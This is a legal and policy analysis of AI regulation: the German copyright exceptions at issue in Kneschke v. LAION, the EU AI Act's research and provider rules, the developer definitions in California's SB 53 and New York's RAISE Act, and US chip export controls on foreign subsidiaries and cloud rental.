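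Baio's point about accountability also applies outside copyright. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. According to Fortune, the observatory urged everyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. LAION could correct its own list but not the copies and models that other people had already made from it. LAION, a volunteer group that spent $10,000 on its main dataset, also probably could not pay much in damages.

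### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to find information such as patterns and correlations. Germany's Copyright Act has two exceptions that allow copying for this purpose, both based on a 2019 EU directive:

| | Section 44b | Section 60d |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Anyone with lawful access | Universities, research institutes and other institutions that conduct scientific research |
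| Purpose | Any, including commercial | Scientific research |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | Yes, but for online works only in machine-readable form | No |
| Conditions on the organization | None | It must pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a state-recognized public mandate |

A research organization loses the Section 60d exception if it works with a company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. A company could therefore pay for an entire dataset without ending the exception, as long as it either lacked decisive influence over the nonprofit or received the data at the same time as everyone else. This control test is more lenient than the one in the UK's merger rules, under which material influence alone is enough for a review.

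### Kneschke v. LAION

The case concerned one photograph. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from a stock agency's website, whose terms of use prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content. Kneschke asked for an order to stop the copying, not for damages.

On September 27, 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Section 60d. It held that building a dataset can count as research even if it produces no new knowledge, because researchers can use the data to gain knowledge later. The court found LAION's purpose non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies also used the data. It considered LAION's organization and financing as a nonprofit irrelevant to whether the purpose was non-commercial.

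Kneschke's evidence about LAION's ties to companies also failed. The court said that two members' jobs at a company did not prove that the company had a decisive influence on LAION's research. It did not decide whether the $5,000 offer amounted to preferential access, because nothing showed that the company involved had such influence. Kneschke had to prove both decisive influence and preferential access. This burden makes the limit on company ties hard to enforce, since a photographer cannot normally see a nonprofit's internal records before suing it.

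The court doubted that LAION could also rely on Section 44b. It thought the agency's ban might count as machine-readable even though it was written in ordinary language, because AI programs can now understand such text.

Hamburg's appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), says that both exceptions applied. The court agreed that creating the dataset was research and that no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. On Section 44b, it found that the agency's ban was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the photo in 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that a program would have had to interpret the ban's wording, which the court believed software could not yet do.

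The appeal ruling made LAION's research status less important to the outcome, because under Section 44b a commercial company could have made the same copy. Research status matters most when a website has a valid opt-out, because a company must obey it but a research organization may ignore it.

Kneschke appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's notice of a hearing on September 3, 2026. On September 9, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the date of their decision. A referral would leave the meaning of both exceptions open until the EU court ruled.

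The EU court is already considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, wrote on November 3, 2026, that the general exception usually covers AI training if the developer has lawful access to the works (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The court often follows such opinions but does not have to.

### Whether a commercial user inherits the exception

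A later commercial user does not inherit LAION's research exception. Pesch treats LAION's downloads and the later downloads by developers of image generators as separate acts of copying, each needing its own legal basis. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) notes that the dispute was only about the creation of the dataset. The Hamburg Regional Court also remarked that research by commercial companies does not qualify for the Section 60d exception.

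If a photographer's website has a valid machine-readable opt-out, LAION may still download a photo to check its caption and then publish the link. The dataset saves companies the work of finding and sorting images. But a company that follows the link to download the photo for training makes its own copy, and Section 44b does not allow it to ignore the opt-out.

The company's position is better if the nonprofit also trains the model, which was part of what Baio described. The company can then take the finished model without downloading any photos. Its main copyright risk would come from works the model has memorized and can reproduce almost exactly.

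In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on memorization in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that Section 44b covers copying to build training data but not copying during training itself. It also held OpenAI liable when simple prompts produced the lyrics. Pesch argues that training counts as data mining but that memorizing a work goes beyond it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that sells access to a nonprofit's model could be liable for the model's outputs, even if it did not help collect the data.

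Companies may also be able to avoid German law by training elsewhere. Yew and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

Scholars disagree about how much the research exception helps commercial developers. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era* describes a study that finds publishers' fears of unpaid AI training "largely misplaced", because the exception covers only non-commercial research by a narrow group of organizations. Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training* describes another study, which warns that developers could misuse the exception by working with research organizations, especially if courts define those organizations broadly. The first study is right that companies cannot use the exception themselves, but the Hamburg courts defined research organizations broadly enough to include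 a volunteer association whose members worked for AI companies.

### The AI Act's research exemption

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions of its own. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A commercial developer can plainly use Article 2(8), but only until release. Article 2(6) has no such time limit, so it matters more who can claim it.

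The legal scholar Liane Colonna addressed this question in a 2023 paper on the draft Act. An abstract in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) starts from the point that the drafters overlooked how often modern research combines public and private bodies. Yew and colleagues cite Colonna for the argument that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. Colonna also considered it unfair for organizations to claim the exemption while keeping their results secret, but the Act does not require them to publish.

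Kostov (2026) reads the words "sole purpose" as separating science from research aimed at a product. This makes Colonna's loophole less useful to a company that plans to sell its model, and such a company can rely on Article 2(8) until release anyway. The loophole would be more useful to a company that used a powerful model in its own laboratory for years without selling it. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that EU law has no common definition of scientific research, so it is uncertain whether such use would qualify.

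That article also gives easier examples. A system that researchers build and use only in a laboratory is exempt, while a diagnostic system in routine patient care is not. The Act still covers a commercial tool even if a buyer uses it only for research, which is consistent with Recital 25 (AI Act Explorer). It is unclear whether the exemption applies when a developer builds a system for practical use and later decides to use it only for research.

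Yew and colleagues suggest several ways for exempt research to end up in products. The same team may work on both, and research datasets may enter commercial projects because a company has lost track of where its data came from. A company could also do this deliberately, or classify work as research while knowing that some of it will probably end up in products. In another scenario, a large company uses exempt research to tie up talented staff and patents until its competitors have gone, then gives up the exemption and starts selling.

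In all these cases the Act applies once the product is on the market, so the exemption mostly delays the developer's duties. The delay can still matter if the developer kept poor records during the research and can no longer say what data went into the model.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models help identify when a model reaches the market. In one example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's online repository counts as the model's provider. Publishing a model can therefore end the EU research exemption even if the developer charges nothing. New York's frontier AI law instead exempts universities engaged in academic research.

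### A nonprofit's model in a company's product

Suppose a German nonprofit trains a general-purpose image model and publishes it free under an open-source licence. An unrelated company then sells access to the model under its own brand in the EU.

| Step | Copyright | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit collects images and trains the model | It can use Section 60d to collect images despite opt-outs, but courts may not extend this to works the model memorizes | Article 2(8) exempts this work |
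| The nonprofit publishes the model | It may be liable for memorized works in the model | It probably becomes the model's provider, and owes a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| The company sells access | It cannot use the nonprofit's exception, and may be liable for outputs that copy protected works | It becomes the provider of its own AI system, with duties that depend on the use, such as marking images as AI-generated |
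| The company retrains the model on new images | It needs its own legal basis for copying them | It becomes the provider of the modified model if the change is large enough |

For the last step, the Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

If the company had trained the same model itself and kept it closed, it would also have had to give technical documentation to regulators and information to businesses that built on the model. The open-source licence removes these two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. In return, the nonprofit lets anyone inspect and use the model.

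The nonprofit might argue that it is not a provider. The Act's definition of the market covers free products only if someone supplies them in the course of a commercial activity. A nonprofit with no business connected to its model could say that it never supplied the model in this way. If a court agreed, the model might have no provider, because the company selling access did not develop it. The Commission's repository example counts against this argument, though it is not specifically about nonprofits.

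If the company had commissioned the model and marketed it under its own name, the company would instead be the provider, even though a nonprofit had trained it.

These duties do not determine who would pay a photographer whose work was in the training data. If the nonprofit copied the photo unlawfully, the photographer could sue the nonprofit, which may have little money. To recover damages from the company under copyright law, the photographer would probably have to show that the model contained the photo or reproduced it for a customer.

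## Frontier AI statutes: which company in a group counts as the developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on the company that trained the frontier model, but the revenue of its whole corporate group helps determine how extensive those duties are. Earlier bills in both states would have told courts to disregard corporate structures built to avoid liability, but neither state enacted that rule.

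### The tests in California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and RAISE follows on January 1, 2027. New York's legislature passed a first version of RAISE in June 2025. In 2026, before that version took effect, it substituted a text much closer to California's. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are now almost identical:

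- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and suits a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.
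- Affiliate has its usual meaning of a person connected to the developer by control, and that control can run through other companies.

All of the group's revenue counts toward the threshold, including revenue unrelated to AI, and a parent cannot keep a subsidiary under it by putting holding companies between them. But neither law defines control, which could mean a majority of the votes, a right to appoint directors, or strong influence through contracts. The UK merger rules distinguish several levels of control, but a court applying SB 53 would have to choose a level without guidance from the text.

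The two laws also differ on who can be a "person". New York's definition lists the usual kinds of company and adds any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 uses the word without defining it.

### Duties that only large developers owe

Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk, the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight.

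| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | No duty | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of any outside testing |
| Serious safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York | The same |
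| Use of models inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

As the last row shows, the fines in both statutes apply only to large developers, so a small developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law but doesn't face those fines. California's attorney general might still sue it under the state's unfair competition law, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. Employees can also sue in California if a frontier developer of any size retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk.

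That whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. A late amendment removed contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A developer that hires an outside firm to test its models therefore has fewer protected people than one that runs the same tests with its own staff. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, although the original bill did.

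### Ownership filings and universities in New York

Unlike SB 53, RAISE requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

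The office opened registration in November 2026, and on November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each held roughly a quarter of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. They would appear in OpenAI's filing while the company is private, but stakes of that size would drop off the list after its planned public offering. Section 1428 also does not mention licences, cloud contracts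 or vetoes, which can give an investor influence without many shares. The office could fill these gaps by using its power to ask for more information.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes outdated. This requirement would have revealed SpaceX's purchase of xAI, but it would have revealed xAI's quiet loss of benefit-corporation status only if the office had asked about legal form.

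New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A company that pays for a university's research does not get the exemption, but it may not need it. If a university trained a frontier model as research and then gave it to a company, the university would be exempt and the company would not have trained the model. A court could avoid this result by finding that training a model for a company is not academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption, so a university with more than $500 million in revenue could be a large frontier developer in California.

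### The clauses that disappeared

SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024, had two anti-avoidance clauses. They are in section 22606(c) of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The first voided contract terms that would let a developer escape liability under the act or make customers take over that liability in return for access to its products. For example, a developer could not require a hospital that used its model to pay the developer's fines.

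The second clause concerned corporate structure. A court had to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable, so that the state could collect the full amount from any of them, if it found two things:

1. When they set up their corporate structure, the companies took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
2. As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction.

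This went beyond ordinary veil piercing because it required the court to act once it made both findings. The state would not have needed to show that the companies had mixed their accounts or that the subsidiary was a sham. But purpose is hard to prove, because companies rarely write down that they created a subsidiary to avoid paying, and most subsidiaries also have an ordinary commercial purpose. The second condition would also have excluded a structure like Johnson & Johnson's first talc subsidiary, which had access to more money than it was likely to owe.

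The clause would have done little for injured people who sued a developer themselves, because it applied to recovery under its own section, and only the attorney general could bring a case under that section. A violation that caused harm could still cost 10% of the market price of the computing used for training, or $30 million for a model with $300 million in computing costs.

New York's sponsors copied both clauses into the RAISE bill introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and added a third. Under the third clause, if a company transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the recipient took over the developer's duties. By June, the amended bill of the same title kept only this third clause, and the 2026 text removed it.

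| | SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | RAISE, March 2025 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voids contracts that shift liability | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disregards corporate formalities | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Passes duties to a model's new owner | No | Yes | Yes | No, but requires a new ownership filing | No |
| Counts affiliates' revenue | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
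| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of computing cost | 5% of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The bills do not explain why legislators removed the clauses. In California, the Assembly committee says legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits.

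Losing the first two clauses matters less under the current laws than it would have under SB 1047. A parent has little reason to create a new corporate structure to avoid a $1 million fine, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE creates a claim for damages. Ordinary injury lawsuits involve larger sums, and limited liability still applies to them. RAISE also expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible for a harm.

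The loss of the transfer clause leaves a more practical gap, because it is unclear who has to report a serious incident caused by a frontier model that has been sold. Suppose a bankrupt developer sells its frontier model, as Character.AI sold its much less valuable models in 2026. The buyer does not count as a frontier developer because it has not trained a frontier model. The seller still counts as one, but it no longer controls the model and may soon cease to exist.

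The old clause would not have covered every such case, because it applied only when the seller kept no rights. After a licence-and-hire deal, for example, the start-up still owns its technology, so it would have remained the responsible developer even without its engineers.

### Four ways to organize a training run

The table applies the current definitions to four made-up cases. In the second, the spinout has $50 million in revenue and its former parent has $3 billion.

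| Arrangement | Computing operations | Revenue that counts | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A subsidiary without revenue trains a model for a parent with $3 billion in revenue | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | The subsidiary is a large frontier developer |
| (b) A spinout trains a model, and its former parent holds a licence and a 30% stake without votes | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million, or $3.05 billion if the former parent controls it | The spinout is a frontier developer, but probably not a large one |
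| (c) One firm trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another firm adds 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 in total | Each firm's own | The first firm is not a frontier developer, and the second may be |
| (d) A lab with $2 billion from investors and no revenue trains a model | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | The lab is a frontier developer, but not a large one |

The affiliate rule works well in case (a). Without it, the group could avoid most of both laws by putting research in a company that sells nothing. But the parent's revenue only makes the subsidiary "large" and does not make the parent a developer, so the state would have to fine the subsidiary. It might hold the parent liable by arguing that the parent "initiated the training", which is enough under both definitions if the parent also used or intended to use the necessary computing power. In New York it could also argue that the two companies acted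 in concert.

A developer must publish its report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. In case (a), if the subsidiary hands the model to its parent and the parent sells access to the public, the report is due at the handover only if the parent counts as a third party. If it does not, the subsidiary has not deployed the model and the parent has deployed it without being the developer, so neither has to publish the report. A California court would probably avoid this reading, since SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

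Case (b) depends on the undefined word "control". A 30% stake without votes would not usually amount to control, and neither would an ordinary licence. The answer could change if the former parent also had a veto over the budget or was the spinout's only supplier of computing power. New York's ownership filing would help officials judge control, but only large developers have to file. A spinout that believes it is independent will not file, so officials will not see the stake that might show otherwise. The FDA had the same difficulty with compounding pharmacies' records.

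The laws also do not specify whether the revenue test counts the revenue of last year's affiliates or of this year's. If the parent sold its controlling stake in December 2026, the spinout's test for 2027 would look back at 2026, when the two companies were affiliates for most of the year.

Case (c) exposes the worst drafting problem. Both laws count the original training run together with later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and each firm used only 6 × 10^25 operations. On a strict reading, the finished model would be a frontier model without a frontier developer.

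*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay critical of the bill, takes the strict view and concludes that firms that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A reader replied in the comments that the original training run seems to count no matter who carried it out. That reading would cover case (c), but it is far too broad, because a start-up that made a tiny adjustment to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer.

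Under SB 1047's separate rule for fine-tuning, a firm became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. That rule was clearer, but it would not have settled case (c) either, because the first firm's model was too small to be covered.

New York's statute works better if the two firms planned the work together, because it treats a group acting in concert as one person, and the group used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It doesn't solve the problem if the second firm just downloaded the first firm's model from the internet.

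In case (d), the lab is fairly clearly not yet a large developer under the text, because money from investors is not revenue. It has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework and faces no fines. It becomes a large developer in the calendar year after its revenue, combined with that of any affiliates, passes $500 million. If it released a very successful model in January, it could sell access for nearly 12 months before that happened.

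The June 2025 version of RAISE would have treated this lab as a large developer because it set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations then takes about 139 million chip-hours and costs $278 million. A spending test is harder to avoid by using a company without revenue, since someone has to pay for the chips. However, as computing gets cheaper, larger runs fall below the threshold. At these prices a run of just over 10^26 operations costs $139 million, and a 30% fall in prices would bring it under $100 million.

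### The EU's provider test

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider does not depend on revenue, so the spinout in case (b) and the lab in case (d) would both be providers once they released their models in the EU. Both models would also be far above the Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

A provider can develop a model itself or have someone else develop it, and the second option addresses a gap in the American definitions. If a large company pays an unaffiliated lab to train a model and sells the model under its own brand, the large company is the provider. Under SB 53, the lab would be the developer unless the state could show that the large company initiated the training, and the lab may be too small for the main duties to apply.

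For a corporate group, the provider test usually depends on branding. If a parent has its subsidiary train a model and then markets it under the parent's name, the parent is the provider. If the subsidiary releases the model under its own name, the subsidiary is the provider. The definition does not combine affiliates into one provider, so a group can largely choose which of its companies has the provider's duties. There is no revenue threshold for the group to avoid this way, but it could still choose a company with few assets.

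Case (c) is also clearer under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model if it uses more than one-third of the computing used for the original training. The second firm used as much computing as the original training, so it is the provider of the modified model. The first firm would have its own duties if it had released the original model in the EU.

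Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market in its terms, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider. This ensures that some company is responsible for the model when it reaches Europeans. But the new provider may be unable to do what the Act requires, such as summarizing training data it has never seen. A developer could also exclude the EU in its licence while accepting that some customers will ignore the term. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could reach a different one.

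The EU test generally applies only when a model reaches the market, whereas SB 53 and RAISE apply from the start of training and require large developers to assess the risks of models they use only inside the company. A lab that built a very powerful model and kept it for its own research would have more obligations in California than in Europe if its group had enough revenue.

### Criticism of the thresholds

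The main objection to a revenue threshold is that revenue does not measure danger. *More on SB 53* argues that a model of this size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". It adds that large buyers may outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms, which is regulatory arbitrage through legal form. It also predicts that the threshold will distort how firms grow, because a company's obligations jump when its revenue passes $500 million.

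According to the essay, SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of any size, so the essay does not call for start-ups to face the same duties. It accepts the practical argument for exempting them, which is that an expensive compliance program would protect established companies from new competitors. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

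For now, the exemption probably covers few of the most capable developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue well above $500 million, and Google and Meta would too even if their AI businesses earned nothing. The exemption matters more for a new lab with wealthy investors, or for a team that has left one of these companies and has a large budget but no product.

The essay also criticizes the threshold for counting revenue from any business. About 9,100 US companies, including banks and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and the law might discourage them from training their own models. This drawback seems minor, because very few of them would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Counting only AI revenue would make it much easier for a group to stay under the threshold, since it could record its AI sales as income from advertising or cloud services.

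Compute thresholds are closer to the source of the risk, but developers can dispute what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported a training cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. This method, called distillation, lets a developer put much of the expense into a "teacher" model and report only the cost of the cheaper "student".

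Distillation could also divide a developer's duties between companies. Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. A second company uses the teacher's outputs to train a student model with 5 × 10^25 operations, then sells the student to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act clearly counts the teacher's computing toward the student's total, so the second company may have no duties under either law. The June 2025 version of RAISE covered a student of a frontier model if the student's computing cost more than $5 million.

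Casper and colleagues would count all the computing used in a project, including computing used to train a teacher model. They would also treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that companies could not split a training run between them. In case (c), two firms with a contract would together count 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A firm that downloaded an unrelated developer's open model would count only its own 6 × 10^25. It often cannot find out how much computing went into the original, and anyone else could have started from the same model.

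That exception creates its own loophole, because a developer could publish a half-trained model and then continue from it as if it were someone else's. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting open models that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the new project began. But their definition of a developer depends on a formal partnership, so it might miss two firms with only an informal understanding. New York's phrase "acting in concert" fits that case better, but officials would have to prove that the firms coordinated.

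They also recommend separate triggers for computing and cost, so that a model exceeding either threshold would be covered. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE required a model to exceed both, which gave developers two ways to avoid coverage. They note that lawmakers may prefer to regulate the developer instead of each model, because a single developer may release many similar models.

California has a weak process for revising its definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can make the changes. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which would be a good reason to define control and settle case (c). An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general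 adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

### Federal bills that would displace these laws

Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Two proposals from 2026 would override them. One is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June, which would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

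A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would give the federal government much more power than either state has. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If the government can block a release, it has less need to collect fines from a subsidiary, but it still needs to know which company it can order to stop.

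New York opened its registration portal two months later, and large developers there still face the January 1 deadline. A federal law that overrode state laws could also displace Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. If the federal law didn't define control or cover the transfer of a model, the gaps in the state definitions would exist nationwide.

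## Chip export controls and foreign subsidiaries

Until November 2026, US law generally allowed a Chinese AI company that could not import Nvidia's best chips to rent them from a data center in another country. The United States has written two rules against using foreign entities to get around its export controls. The Affiliates Rule of 2025 is based on who owns the buyer. Officials suspended it after six weeks as part of a trade deal with China. The data-center rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is based on who receives the computing power.

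### Destinations, lists and headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a license. For the most advanced AI chips, this depends first on the destination. Sellers need a license to ship them to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

BIS also restricts particular companies by name, mainly through its Entity List. A seller needs a license to supply a listed company, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse the application (BIS, 2025). These restrictions traditionally applied only to the legal entity on the list. Thompson Coburn's *Department of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing “Affiliate” Rule* (2025) explains that BIS used a "legally distinct" standard, under which a separate subsidiary escaped some of its listed parent's restrictions, so a seller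 could supply it with goods that the parent could not buy without a license.

BIS closed this route for advanced chips in November 2023. Since then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, sellers have needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another embargoed country, wherever the buyer is located. BIS cast doubt on this requirement in May 2025 by saying it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. About a year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports.

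Renting chips through the cloud did not require an export license, because the chips never went to the customer. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. A Chinese lab could train the same model on the same type of chip in Shanghai or Malaysia, but only the Shanghai arrangement needed a license.

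| How a Chinese company gets the computing power | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It imports advanced chips into China | License | License | License |
| Its unlisted subsidiary buys them in Malaysia | Generally no license | License, though the rule was in doubt for a year | License |
| It rents them in another company's Malaysian data center | Generally no license | Generally no license | License above a set amount of computing power |

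### Rental, disputed purchases and smuggling

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has a lawful business renting Chinese firms computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), officials suspect it of also smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through the country to Malaysia.

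The rental business was generally lawful at the time, even if its customers wanted to avoid the chip ban. Moving the chips to China without a license would have been illegal, whatever the company's structure. Renting and smuggling can look the same in an exporter's records, since in both cases the chips are shipped to Malaysia and a Chinese company ends up using them, so inspectors have to check whether the servers are still in Malaysia.

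Purchases by subsidiaries during the year when it was unclear whether the license requirement still applied are harder to classify. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licenses. BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed, which would make such purchases violations rather than lawful planning. A buyer could reply that BIS caused the confusion. The May 2026 guidance avoided much of the practical problem by letting "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it did not define the term.

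### The Affiliates Rule

The 2023 headquarters requirement covers only advanced chips. For other goods, and for listed companies based outside the embargoed countries, a subsidiary could still buy what its parent could not. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to end this. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* calls the rule a "marked improvement" over a standard that ignored companies' ties to listed ones.

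Under the rule, a foreign company automatically faces Entity List restrictions if listed companies own at least 50% of it. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce rule applies Entity List and other restrictions* adds that ownership can be direct or indirect and that the stakes of several listed owners count together. If the owners face different restrictions, the company they own is subject to the strictest ones. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on a list of military buyers and by some people and firms under Treasury sanctions.

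BIS modeled its 50 percent test on one the Treasury uses for sanctions, according to Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS’s New 50 Percent Rule*. Under the Treasury's test, once listed owners hold 50% of a company, that company's whole stake in the next company down the chain counts, without being multiplied by the owners' percentage.

Suppose a listed company, A, owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 30% of a data-center company in Malaysia. Another listed company, B, owns 20% of the data-center company directly, and unlisted investors own the remaining 50%.

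| | A owns 60% of the holding company | A owns 49% of the holding company |
|---|---|---|
| Is the holding company restricted? | Yes | No |
| Listed ownership of the data-center company | 30% + 20% = 50% | 20% |
| Is the data-center company restricted? | Yes | No |
| A's economic share of the data-center company | 18% | 14.7% |

If A sold 11% of the holding company to an unlisted investor, the rule would no longer apply to either company, but A's share of the data center's profits would hardly change. A might also keep control of the holding company through a contract or a right to appoint directors. A fixed percentage is easier for exporters to apply, but it is also easier for companies to plan around. California's and New York's AI laws have the opposite weakness, because they count affiliates by control but do not define it.

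The affiliate rule requires exporters to investigate who owns their customers. It added a new "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping. If the exporter cannot determine the exact ownership percentages, the strictest Entity List requirements apply, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce publishes interim final rule implementing affiliate rule* (2025).

### Suspended for minerals

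The Affiliates Rule was in effect only from September 29 to November 9, 2025. After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend it for a year. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, and promised general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to American users (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025)).

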